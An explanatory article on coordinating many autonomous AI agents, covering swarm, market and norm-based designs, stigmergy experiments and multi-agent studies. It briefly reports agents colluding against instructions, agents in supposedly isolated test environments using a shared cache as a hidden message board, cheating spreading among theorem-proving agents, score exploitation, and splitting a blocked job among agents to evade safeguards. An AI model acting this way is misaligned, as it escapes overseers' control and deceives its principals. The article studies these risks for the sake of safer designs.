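# Coordinating Many Autonomous AI Agents: Swarm, Market and Norm-Based Designs

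## What coordination among agents requires

Multi-agent coordination is the problem of getting many separate programs, each choosing its own actions, to work in the same place without repeating, blocking or undoing one another's work. Sifakis (2026) recounts in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that it became a research field in the 1980s and drew on game theory and earlier work on computer networks. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made it a practical matter because they can run agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction.

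*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or code editor, observes the result and starts again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary software that prompts the model and turns its text into actions. Words like "negotiate" and "collude" describe how these programs behave, without implying anything about understanding or intent.

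Copies of a trained model are cheap to run, so an owner who wants more work done can start more agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for using multiple agents: parts of a job may have to happen at the same time, the whole job may be too complex for one agent to manage, and a group can keep working when a member fails.

A run at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how large a coordinated group of agents can be. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working at once proved that a smooth flow can break down under a smooth outside force, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents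 sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). People did much of the coordinating. Staff gave some groups the versions of the problem that ask for a proof and others the versions that ask for a disproof. When nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents over from other problems. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and prompt the groups again.

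Reid and colleagues consulted companies for the Australian government and found that, as of mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents. Coding tools were an exception because they start worker agents to handle parts of a job. Agents working for different employees may also interact through shared documents, calendars and code without anyone planning it.

### Dependencies, and whose goals they serve

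Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". If no activity depends on another, there is nothing to coordinate. The definition is deliberately broad and covers ant colonies and companies as well as computers.

The most familiar dependency is a shared resource. If three workers in a machine shop need the same machine, they can take turns in order of arrival, work in preassigned slots, let a manager decide, or bid for it. The same methods work for assigning tasks, because a worker's time is also a scarce resource. Without a way to assign tasks, two agents may do the same job while another goes undone. Copies of one model with the same instructions seem especially likely to choose the same job.

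Activities also depend on each other's output. Whoever needs a part or a file has to know when it is ready, receive it, and be able to use it, which is why factories and software projects have standards. Timing matters too. If two programs read the same bank balance, and each adds a deposit and writes back its own total, one deposit is lost. Someone or something also has to decide how to divide a large goal into subtasks. Common message formats for agents do not solve any of these problems. As Sifakis points out, they provide the channels but do not specify what agents should communicate, or why they would.

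Whom the agents work for largely determines how hard a dependency is to manage. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. All the agents in the Navier–Stokes run had one principal and one goal. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different principals, who both want a deal but disagree about the price. A single owner can inspect and change every agent. If the agents have different owners, each owner can do this only with its own agents and has to rely on contracts, a platform's rules or its own checks when dealing with the others.

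Having a single owner is less of a guarantee than it used to be that agents will act as the owner intends. Malone and Crowston wrote that a programmer usually has complete control over the incentives of a program module, but this does not carry over to language models. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites cases of agents that colluded despite instructions not to.

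### Two small games

Game theorists usually test whether a set of choices will last by checking whether it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and a game can have several. Two small games illustrate both points.

Two cars meet on a narrow road. In each cell, the first number is the first car's payoff and the second is the other car's.

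| | Second car keeps left | Second car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First car keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First car keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both cars keep left, either car's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it switched, so this is an equilibrium. So is both keeping right. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one over the other, and two drivers who each toss a coin will fail half the time. They need a shared convention. Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when agents learn different conventions, using two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy on the American practice of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on the Indian practice of yielding to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Forty scenes is a small test, but the training clearly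 made the pair worse, because each copy had learned a rule that works only if the other follows it too.

The second game is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who are each tempted to testify against the other. Here, two sellers can each hold a high price or undercut the other.

| | Second seller holds | Second seller undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
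| **First seller undercuts** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each seller earns more by undercutting, whatever the other does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps its price, and 1 instead of 0 if the other also undercuts. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to undercut and earn 1 each, although both would earn 3 if neither did.

Agents can solve the driving game by talking. If one car announces "left", the other has no reason to disbelieve it, and both are better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, a seller's promise to hold the price is not credible by itself, because the seller gains by breaking it. Cooperation requires changing the payoffs or removing the option to undercut. Repetition can change the payoffs, because sellers who expect to keep meeting can punish undercutting later. Holding the price can then be an equilibrium as well.

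Whether reaching 3, 3 would be good depends on how it affects people other than the players. If "hold" means fishing within the limit and "undercut" means overfishing, everyone hopes the players reach 3, 3. But if the players are two sellers, 3, 3 is a cartel, and their customers pay higher prices.

### A central planner and three alternatives

The simplest way to coordinate agents is orchestration, in which one manager agent runs the others. *Agents that Matter* (2026) defines the arrangement as an orchestrator that assigns subtasks, exchanges findings with each worker over several rounds and writes the final answer. In a small example from OpenAI's developer documentation, an agent gives the notes for each of two software releases to a separate subagent, waits for both results and merges them into one summary. All information flows through the manager, which makes the decisions, and the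 workers comply because they have no other source of work.

A central manager can limit the spread of errors. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that groups of agents working without contact amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked the work. But the system then depends on a single manager, which can take in only so much information. In mathematical models summarised by Malone and Crowston, centralised schemes had lower coordination costs than decentralised markets but were more vulnerable when a processor failed. When the agents belong to rival firms, it is also unclear who would own the manager. Swarm, market and norm-based designs all work without a central manager.

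In a swarm, many similar agents act on what they find around them, with no one in charge. They coordinate through stigmergy, in which one agent leaves a trace in the shared surroundings and a later one reacts to it, as ants do with scent trails. Each agent decides what to do at the moment of acting. No agreement binds it to a result, and the pattern lasts only as long as the traces keep steering agents the same way. For software agents, the surroundings may be a document, a code repository or a message board. Anthropic came close to this design when it gave 45 agents the same prompt, to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and a shared forum for coordination. The one central element was a separate arbiter agent that ruled on whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

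A market passes information as prices and bids. Malone and Crowston describe a 1981 scheme for computer networks in which a program with a task announces it, other programs decide whether to bid, and the announcer picks a winner. Each participant decides only about its own offers. Under ideal conditions, the overall allocation is optimal in a certain technical sense even though all participants act for their own benefit. Payments and contracts hold the agents to the result, which requires someone who can make a defaulter pay. Markets also work better when bids are honest. A single owner can try to build bidders that report their true costs, but agents of different principals may gain by misstating theirs, so much of the work on auctions concerns rules that reward honest bidding.

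Norms are shared expectations about what agents may, must or must not do. The information that passes between agents is evidence of how others behave and what happens to those who deviate. Some norms have an author, such as a legislature or platform owner, and others develop through repeated interactions. The two games show why only some norms need outside enforcement. A convention like keeping left enforces itself once most agents follow it, but a norm against overfishing needs an institution, meaning a set of norms and the means to monitor compliance, punish violations and change the rules. The institution can punish a forbidden act afterwards or, in software, block it before it takes effect.

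Real systems mix these freely. OpenAI's mathematical agents exchanged messages within their groups while staff steered from above.

### How groups fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, as with the two yielding cars. Such a group has a best joint outcome, and the failure is how far the agents fall short of it. Conflict is failure among agents whose goals overlap only in part. It covers any outcome that could be changed to make someone better off and no one worse off, so it includes overfishing as well as fighting. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as in the cartel.

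The distinction matters for forecasting. Better models should miscoordinate less, since they communicate and predict each other better. But Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse with capability, because in those cases the agents' own goals differ from the outcome that others want, as when sellers form a cartel.

They also name seven risk factors that can produce these failures more or less regardless of what the agents want:

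- Information asymmetries: one side knows something the other does not, which can lead to deception or spoil a bargain.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and competition favour agents with undesirable habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents react to each other's reactions. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon pushed each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook.
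- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make promises that others believe, or they can make threats that others do.
- Emergent agency: the group acquires abilities or goals that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: groups open up new kinds of attack, for instance by splitting a job that safeguards would block among several agents.

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of this work, said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

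### What a fair test needs

A group of agents uses more computation than one agent, and much of the early evidence for groups did not account for this. If K agents talk for T rounds, they make roughly K × T calls to the model, so comparing them with a single call mixes up the benefit of talking with the benefit of extra computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates this with results from an earlier study of debate, in which five agents answer a question and then revise after reading each other's answers. A single run averaged 67.0% correct and debate 71.5%, while a majority vote over the five agents' first answers scored 74.7%. The vote also took fewer model calls than the debate, since it needed only those first answers.

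*PACE* proposes crediting a group of agents with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the resource in question. If a baseline did as well using no more of that resource, the gain does not count. Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single run and a baseline of several independent samples was also available. In 53 of them, the group did no better than that baseline.

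Reading is a large part of the bill. If each agent reads only its peers' latest messages, a debate costs as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes itself, as opposed to reading them in the prompt. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that makes 10 + 10 = 20 answers. A fair opponent for five debating agents is thus a vote among about twenty that never talk.

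Discussion among agents often adds little on exam questions because, when every agent has the same prompt, their messages cannot contain information about the answer that the prompt lacked. Messages can only extend the reasoning, which one agent can do alone. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that need several linked steps when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens. Messages can add information when the evidence is split among agents. For example, if three agents each hold one random bit and must determine whether the number of ones is odd, they need to combine all three bits, because any two reveal nothing about the answer.

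How much multiple agents help depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations with matched computing budgets. Compared with a single agent, results ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis that divides neatly into parts to 70.0% worse on planning where each step depends on the last. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes run includes no comparison with agents that used the same 130 billion tokens but could not communicate, so how much the messages contributed is unknown. Where agents serve different principals, a single agent is not a real alternative, so the sensible baselines are a central planner with the same budget or the same agents without the mechanism under test.

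A score also means more when the best possible result is known. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) takes this approach with puzzles on networks. In one, each agent picks a colour that must differ from its neighbours' colours; in others, agents pair off, elect a leader or reach consensus. A short program can check the answers, so another language model doesn't have to judge them. The experiments also vary the number of agents, which is important because success with one number of agents is weak evidence of success with another. If every agent writes to every other, five agents have 20 one-way channels, 100 have 9,900, and 10,000 would have nearly 100 million.

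Results also vary from run to run. The company Emergence AI ran Emergence World, a simulated town of language-model agents, once with each of four models and once with a mixture. All ten agents in the town that used xAI's Grok died within four days, while all ten in the town that used Google's Gemini survived. These single runs are not enough to rank the models. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town, ran it 79 times with Grok agents, and saw large differences between runs under identical rules.

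Finally, a test should include participants that cheat, including whoever runs the platform. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided their agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the town and checked every action against the rules. There were no crimes while the host was honest. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against innocent agents. With a signed record that each organisation checked for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in 10 runs. Two of the researchers designed the record-keeping protocol, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run. A bigger reservation is that the agents had no means of attacking the protocol itself, so the test doesn't show how it would fare against agents that try to break it.

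## A schedule repaired through traces in a shared document

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed stigmergy in 1959 to explain how termites build large, regular nests when each termite seems to pay little attention to the others. He studied termites rebuilding a nest and concluded that the nest itself triggers the work. A half-finished structure prompts whichever termite comes across it to add material, and the changed structure prompts the next action, by the same termite or another. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes two earlier views. Some biologists thought a colony obeyed laws of its own, like a single organism, but they didn't explain how this worked. Others, notably the French biologist Etienne Rabaud, thought there was little coordination to explain, only many insects doing the same thing in the same place. Grassé's mechanism linked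 the behavior of individual insects to that of the colony.

An experiment on a solitary wasp shows that the insect responds to the trace rather than to a plan. The wasp builds a curved mud funnel over its nest entrance in five stages, and the end of each stage cues the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a partly built funnel. The hole resembled the bare entrance where building normally begins, and the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first.

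*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026) uses the theorist Heylighen's division of such systems into four parts: agents, a medium, the traces agents leave in it, and a rule that links a trace to an action. The trace can be the work itself, like the termites' half-built structure, or a separate marker, like an ant's scent trail.

### Trails that fade

Engineers started with the scent trails. *Ant Colony Optimization* (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006) describes an experiment in which biologists connected a nest of Argentine ants to food by two bridges of equal length. The ants leave pheromone, a scent chemical, where they walk, and tend to follow the stronger trail. They chose at random at first, but one bridge soon had slightly more pheromone by chance, which attracted more ants, until the whole colony used it. Over many repetitions, the colony settled on each bridge about half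 the time. When one bridge was much longer, the ants that happened to take the short one got back first, so the short bridge had a trail earlier, which made later ants more likely to choose it.

Ant colony optimisation turns this into a method for problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni (1996), in *Ant System*, described the original version. Simulated ants each build a route, and the program then updates the trail on every stretch of road:

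new trail = (1 − ρ) × old trail + new deposits

Here ρ is the evaporation rate, the share of the trail that disappears each round. An ant's deposit is a constant divided by the length of its route, so shorter routes get larger deposits.

Suppose ten ants choose between a route of length 1 and a route of length 2. Both trails start at a strength of 1, half of each trail evaporates per round, and each ant deposits 1 divided by the length of its route. The chance of choosing a route is proportional to the strength of its trail. The numbers of ants below are averages, rounded to the nearest half.

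| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Trail at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Ants in round 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Trail after round 1 | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 | 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 |
| Ants in round 2 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Trail after round 2 | 2.75 + 6.5 = 9.25 | 1.5 + 1.75 = 3.25 |

In round 3, about 74% of the ants will take the short route, although no ant has ever compared the two.

Evaporation helps most after a bad start. If nine of the ten ants take the long route in round 1, the short trail stands at 1.5 and the long one at 5, so only 23% of the next ants will take the short route. If later rounds follow the averages, the short trail overtakes the long one in round 4. Without evaporation, it does so only in round 6, because the early deposits remain.

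The full algorithm also makes ants favour nearby cities, which gives them some guidance before any trails have formed. However, it is a single program that waits until every ant has finished, measures all the routes and updates all the trails together. Separate agents have to coordinate without this central step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Aina and Ha, 2025) comes closer to their situation. It simulated up to eight robots, which learned to avoid jams in a narrow tunnel by sensing fading traces of each other's movements.

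### Proposing and testing patches

Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, applied the idea to agents built on language models. The medium is a document, in this case a five-day schedule for a set of meeting rooms, which Rodriguez divides into 20 two-hour blocks. Software gives each block a score called pressure. It rises with empty slots, with double-booked attendees and with uneven use of the rooms, so high pressure marks a block that needs work. The agents never exchange messages. They work in short rounds called ticks:

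1. Each block has a stored number called fitness, which goes up when agents improve the block. At the start of a tick, the software shrinks every block's fitness by a fixed fraction. This is the counterpart of evaporation.
2. Agents propose changes, or patches, to blocks whose pressure is above a threshold. An agent sees the meetings now in that block, the rooms and the unplaced meetings that might fit. It does not see other blocks or other agents' proposals.
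3. The software tries each patch on a separate copy of the schedule and rejects any that fails to lower the pressure. If several patches for one block pass, the best one wins.
4. The winning patches go into the real schedule. The fitness of each changed block rises, and a short cooldown prevents further changes there, which pushes agents towards other blocks.

A double booking adds 2 points to a block's pressure, so a patch will pass if it removes one and changes nothing else, but not if it creates another in the process. Successful patches also appear as examples in later prompts and lose weight as they age, so agents are guided by these markers as well as by the schedule itself.

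A recently improved block has high fitness. As that fitness decays, agents are supposed to check the block again for a better arrangement. The published algorithm does not seem to make this happen, because agents act on a block only when its pressure is above the threshold, and pressure depends on the meetings in the block, which decay does not change. In explaining the results, Rodriguez assumes that fitness affects which blocks get attention, but the equations contain no such link.

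### Why local improvements can add up

Agents that each improve their own part of a document could easily undo one another's work. Rodriguez's argument that they will not do so here rests on potential games, which Monderer and Shapley introduced in 1996. A game is a potential game if there is one number, the potential, that falls whenever any single player makes a change that benefits itself. (Many authors define the potential so that it rises instead.) Each such change lowers the potential, so play can never return to an earlier state. If the game has finitely many possible states, the changes must therefore eventually stop, and the state where they stop is a Nash equilibrium.

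In the schedule, the players are the blocks and the potential is the total pressure. If a block's pressure depends only on what is in that block, any patch that lowers that pressure also lowers the total, so agents don't need to see the whole schedule.

The guarantee weakens when blocks affect each other. Suppose changing one block can raise the pressure of any other by at most ε. With n blocks, a patch that lowers its own block's pressure by δ is certain to lower the total only if δ is greater than (n − 1)ε. With 20 blocks and ε = 0.1, a patch that lowers its own block's pressure by 1 point could raise the pressure of the other blocks by a total of 1.9 points. Some games have no potential. If one agent wants its meeting in the same room as another agent's, and the other agent wants the meetings in different rooms, each move prompts a countermove and they never settle.

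Even when play converges, the result may be poor. The prisoner's dilemma is also a potential game, and if each seller keeps making moves that improve its own payoff, both end up undercutting. Rodriguez's system avoids this problem because its potential is the total that everyone wants to lower. It can still stop too early, at a schedule where every available patch makes some block worse but a coordinated change to several blocks would help.

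Rodriguez also derives a limit on how long convergence can take:

number of ticks ≤ starting pressure ÷ (smallest improvement − (n − 1)ε)

The average starting pressure was 12.7, the smallest improvement was 1, and Rodriguez takes ε to be 0, which gives about 13 ticks. But the proof covers only ticks in which some patch succeeds, and in the experiments pressure stayed the same in 8,713 of 9,873 ticks. The theorem shows that improvement cannot go on forever, but it does not guarantee that an agent will find the improvements that exist. Finding them was evidently the hard part with small language models.

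Taking ε as 0 also depends on a design choice. Unplaced meetings belong to no block, so Rodriguez left them out of the local scores and counted them only in the total. Under the published weights, a patch that ended a double booking by dropping a meeting would lower both the block's pressure and the total, but leave one more meeting to place. Rodriguez does warn that agents may learn to exploit flaws in a score, and that a series of patches can build up hidden dependencies even though each patch passes its test.

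### The meeting-room test

Rodriguez compared five methods in 1,350 runs, 270 for each method. The easy problems had 3 rooms and 20 meetings, 70% of them already placed. The hard ones had 5 rooms and 60 meetings, 30% of them already placed. A run counted as solved if, within 50 ticks, every meeting had a slot and nobody was double-booked.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
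| Pressure field | 86.7% | 43.3% | 15.6% | 48.5% | 617,000 |
| Conversation | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% | 161,000 |
| Hierarchy | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 38,000 |
| Blocks in fixed order | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 46,000 |
| Blocks in random order | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 46,000 |

These are large differences, and sampling error cannot explain them. Whether they come from coordination is another matter, because the baselines were weak.

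The "hierarchy" is a single agent that always works on the block with the highest pressure and tries one patch per tick. If the patch fails, that block still has the highest pressure, so the agent goes back to it. In 180 of the 270 runs it never changed the schedule. A manager that moved on after a few failures would escape this loop. Rodriguez argues that handling one block at a time is inherent in central control, but orchestrators, including the coding tools described earlier, routinely hand jobs to several workers at once. The result is therefore weak evidence about hierarchies in general.

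Conversation is a more serious baseline. A coordinator picks a block, a proposer suggests a change, and a validator criticises it over as many as five turns. This takes between 4 and 12 model calls per tick on a single block, while the pressure field works on several blocks in parallel. The pressure field also used almost four times as many tokens, so the comparison would break the *PACE* rule that a baseline should get at least as much of the resource. Rodriguez answers that the pressure field used fewer tokens per solved problem, but the difference is only 12% (1.27 million against 1.45 million). If each conversation attempt had a one-in-three chance of solving an easy problem, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed about 80% of the time, close to the pressure field's 86.7%. Real attempts at the same problem would probably fail together more often, which would lower that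 figure. The stronger evidence for the pressure field is on the medium and hard problems, where conversation solved none of 180.

Another finding makes it doubtful that coordination among agents was responsible. On easy problems, one agent solved 83.3%, two solved 93.3% and four solved 83.3%. Rodriguez presents this as robustness to the number of agents, but a single agent did as well as four with nobody to coordinate with.

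Removing the ant-like features made little difference either. With everything switched on, the system solved 29 of 30 easy problems (96.7%). Without decay it solved 26 (86.7%), a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.35). The cooldown had no visible effect. The system still solved 27 of 30 when decay, the cooldown and the stored examples were all switched off. That version still had a reliable score, a test before each change, and many attempts in parallel, which together probably account for most of the result.

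Rodriguez also reports that the pressure field left schedules with up to 200 times less pressure than the baselines did, but the reported pressures cannot all be on the same scale. The hierarchy accepted only patches that lowered pressure, yet its average final pressure ranged from 28.6 on easy problems to 88.0 on hard ones, far above the reported average starting pressure of 12.7.

All five methods used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. When progress stalled, the system first made the model's answers more random and then switched to a larger version. Rodriguez expects stronger models to raise every method's score without changing the ranking, but did not test this. A strong model might instead write a conventional scheduling program, and anyone with real meetings to schedule would want to see the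 methods compared with one.

With no one to assign the work, agents also duplicate it, and several may draft patches for the same block when at most one will survive. Paredes García describes the same problem on blockchains, where programs watch a public record for tasks marked "open". If several claim a task at once, all but one lose the fee they paid to try. Blockchain records also do not fade, so an outdated entry keeps attracting agents unless someone has programmed it to expire. *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems* (Paredes García, 2026) treats fading as a separate operation applied after each agent's action, which most digital media lack unless a designer adds it. The designer must then choose a rate. If traces fade too quickly, agents keep redoing finished work, and if they fade too slowly, early mistakes stay in place.

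### Training one rule for every agent

Rodriguez wrote the scores and prompts by hand. In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to follow one local rule and gave every agent a copy. An agent sees the task, its private evidence, an action suggested by that evidence, its current commitment, its remaining budget and the traces on its links to a few neighbours. Each trace concerns a claim and records how new the claim is, how much support and conflict it has met, and how long until the trace expires.

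From this, the model makes a single decision with three parts: what to do, what trace to send, if any, and whether to change its commitment. Agents have no names or roles, and they do not know how many other agents there are. An agent can pass on a trace but cannot strengthen it, and each relay shortens the trace's remaining life. This is a looser form of stigmergy than a shared schedule, because traces travel along links between neighbours rather than staying in a place that any agent can visit.

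Zou and colleagues first trained the smaller model to imitate the decisions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was given one agent's view at a time. They then shuffled and relabelled the agent's neighbours and trained the model to make the same decision regardless. Finally, they used recordings of whole groups in action to train it to predict how the traces around an agent would look after the next round, so that it would learn how an agent's surroundings respond when many agents follow the same rule.

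The main tests used two benchmarks. Silo-Bench splits the information for a task among agents that can each contact only a few others. SwarmBench has spatial tasks, such as pursuit and foraging, in which agents can signal only to nearby agents. The table shows success rates on Silo-Bench for three group sizes.

| Method | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waggle | 86.3% | 79.0% | 58.2% |
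| Agent Distillation | 79.0% | 69.0% | 43.7% |
| Hand-written local rule | 77.6% | 69.7% | 15.0% |
| Ordinary messages | 74.7% | 67.0% | 14.3% |
| No communication | 10.7% | 9.8% | 11.7% |

With 16 agents, the hand-written rule comes within nine points of Waggle. With 64, it does barely better than agents that do not communicate, so a test on small groups would have missed the main difference. Agent Distillation, an existing method that also trains smaller agents on a teacher's examples, is a fairer comparison for Waggle's 58.2% than the figure of about 15% that Zou and colleagues highlight. It reached 43.7%, which suggests that much of the gain comes from training of some kind. On the hardest third of the tasks, Waggle's success rate was only 17.1%. When the group doubled to 128 agents without retraining, Waggle kept 82.9% of its success rate at 64.

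Results on SwarmBench depended on how much the task required agents to agree. In pursuit with 64 agents, Waggle scored 8.23, the best rival 8.21, and agents without communication 7.00. In synchronisation, where agents have to act together, Waggle scored 4.20, the next best 3.10, and agents without communication zero. Waggle fully solved 61% of network puzzles it had not trained on, such as colouring and leader election, compared with 55% for the hand-written rule.

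Zou and colleagues also looked at what happens when new evidence contradicts a conclusion the group has already reached. Groups replaced the old conclusion with a correct one in 80.0% of cases after imitation alone, and in 88.5% after the full training. Removing decay slowed recovery, but most recoveries still happened. Recovery collapsed when agents could no longer reverse a commitment or register conflicting evidence. Together with Rodriguez's inconclusive result, this suggests that fading traces mainly save time, and that the ability to undo a decision matters more. Neither system learned the mechanisms that carry out these operations. In Waggle, hand-written software delivers the traces, checks that each action is legal and removes expired traces.

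### A store that agents did not know they shared

Rodriguez and Zou built their media for coordination. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would coordinate through a medium that nobody had told them was shared. The study was a response to an incident in July 2026, in which agents in OpenAI test environments that were meant to be isolated used a shared software cache as a message board.

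Each run had four agents, all copies of one model. Two of them each had half of a calculation. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 to get C_B, and the other had to add up the digits of 659838 to get C_A. Both had to report C_A times C_B, but neither had the other's number. The remaining two agents had sums they could finish alone. The prompt described "a persistent key/value store attached to this workspace" for saving intermediate work. It did not mention other agents, and entries in the store did not show who had written them.

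In that run, all four agents found the store empty. The two partners saved their halves, 34 and 39, under the names C_B and C_A. When they checked the store again, they saw both names, and each read the value it lacked. Both submitted the right answer, 1326.

Abrahamsson and colleagues tested nine models from three companies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got both partners to the right answer in 48 of 50 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 30 of 40 valid runs. Anthropic's larger Claude Sonnet 5 never did in 50 runs, nor did Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second researcher at the same university then rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without seeing the original code or results. Most of the pattern held, but the share of runs in which GPT-5.4 mini read other agents' entries fell by 28 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 lost 49 of 50 runs because the software rejected the format of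 its replies.

Both teams then changed one condition at a time. For GPT-6 Astra, the number of runs out of 50 in which both partners succeeded was:

| Condition | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store | 49 | 47 |
| Separate private stores, same prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Shared store, without "check your workspace again before submitting" | 1 | 0 |
| Shared store that already holds both halves | 50 | 50 |

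The comparison with private stores shows that the values travelled through the shared one, since the agents' prompts and tools were otherwise identical. The sentence about checking the workspace mattered because of timing. Every partner looked at the store at the start, before it held anything. With the sentence, nearly all of them looked again after the other half had appeared. Without it, none looked again, and many also stopped saving their own half, so there was less to find.

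The models that failed seldom saved their results. Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved a half in 100 runs of the original experiment, but when both halves were already in the store, both partners succeeded in all 50 runs. Across all models in the main experiment, a listing showed an agent something another agent had written in 501 runs, and in 493 of those some agent read another's entry. A model that seems not to coordinate may therefore start once another source fills the store.

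There is little sign that agents wrote in order to be read. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their halves in all 50 runs, whether the store was shared or private. They could not tell the two conditions apart, so they had no reason to behave differently, but the result does show that they saved their halves even when no other agent could read them. A search of the recorded reasoning in the original experiment found a reference to another worker or process for only 21 of the 381 partner agents that read someone else's entry. Most treated the entry as a variable to look up.

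The experiment made this easier than it might be elsewhere, because the task text gave both partners the same labels, C_A and C_B. When the second researcher reworded the task, GPT-6 Astra's successes fell to 13 of 50, although that version also used a lower reasoning setting. Shared names can also mislead. In the run described above, both agents with self-contained sums saved their answers as "eighth_term", and the later value replaced the earlier one. One of them read back 77, recognised that it was wrong for its own sum and submitted 52. In the reworded version, most of the apparent coordination by GPT-5 nano, a small model, was accidental in this way, and it never produced a correct joint answer.

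Still, unplanned coordination requires only that one agent leaves something behind, that another can find it, and that the second agent's task gives it a use for what it finds. Nothing in Heylighen's four parts requires anyone to intend the result. A solitary wasp's funnel guides the wasp's next step without any record of who built the last one, and notes that an agent saves for itself can guide another agent in the same way. Caches, scratch folders and code repositories meet these conditions, as does the shared library through which cheating spread among theorem-proving agents.

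Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore recommend treating any shared storage as a communication channel. They would give agents separate stores unless sharing is intended, and in shared stores they would prevent name collisions and log who wrote each entry. An operator could then monitor how often agents read each other's entries, excluding name clashes like "eighth_term".

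## Identical agents sharing code, queues and servers

The agents that found each other's notes in a shared store had tasks that took only a few steps. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups that worked as peers for hours and had to share code, a job queue or a server. All the agents in a group ran the same Claude model, mostly with the same instructions, and in most of the tests nobody assigned the work.

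### Searching for flaws and building a game

Searching software for security flaws suits a group, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the others' work. Anthropic usually assigns each agent a separate piece of code, but in the experiment with 45 agents and a forum, the agents chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's stronger models, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

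The group found 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents found 3.2, but the independent agents were told to search only the core directories of each project, and about half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. In the core directories alone, the group found roughly 133 flaws, or 4.9 per million tokens, though that rate also counts the tokens it spent outside them. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure, which seems fair, since chance could easily move the independent agents' count of 21 by four or five. How much the forum helped is unknown, because no third group was free to search the same directories without a forum.

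The group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, of which the group had also found 12. The independent agents' work would therefore have added just nine flaws to the group's total, though Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary because only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this will eventually beat uncoordinated search. A group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

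Agents that depended on each other's work had more trouble. Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser, and gave each group 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. At the end, it counted how many of each group's pull requests (proposed changes to the main version of the code) the agents had merged.

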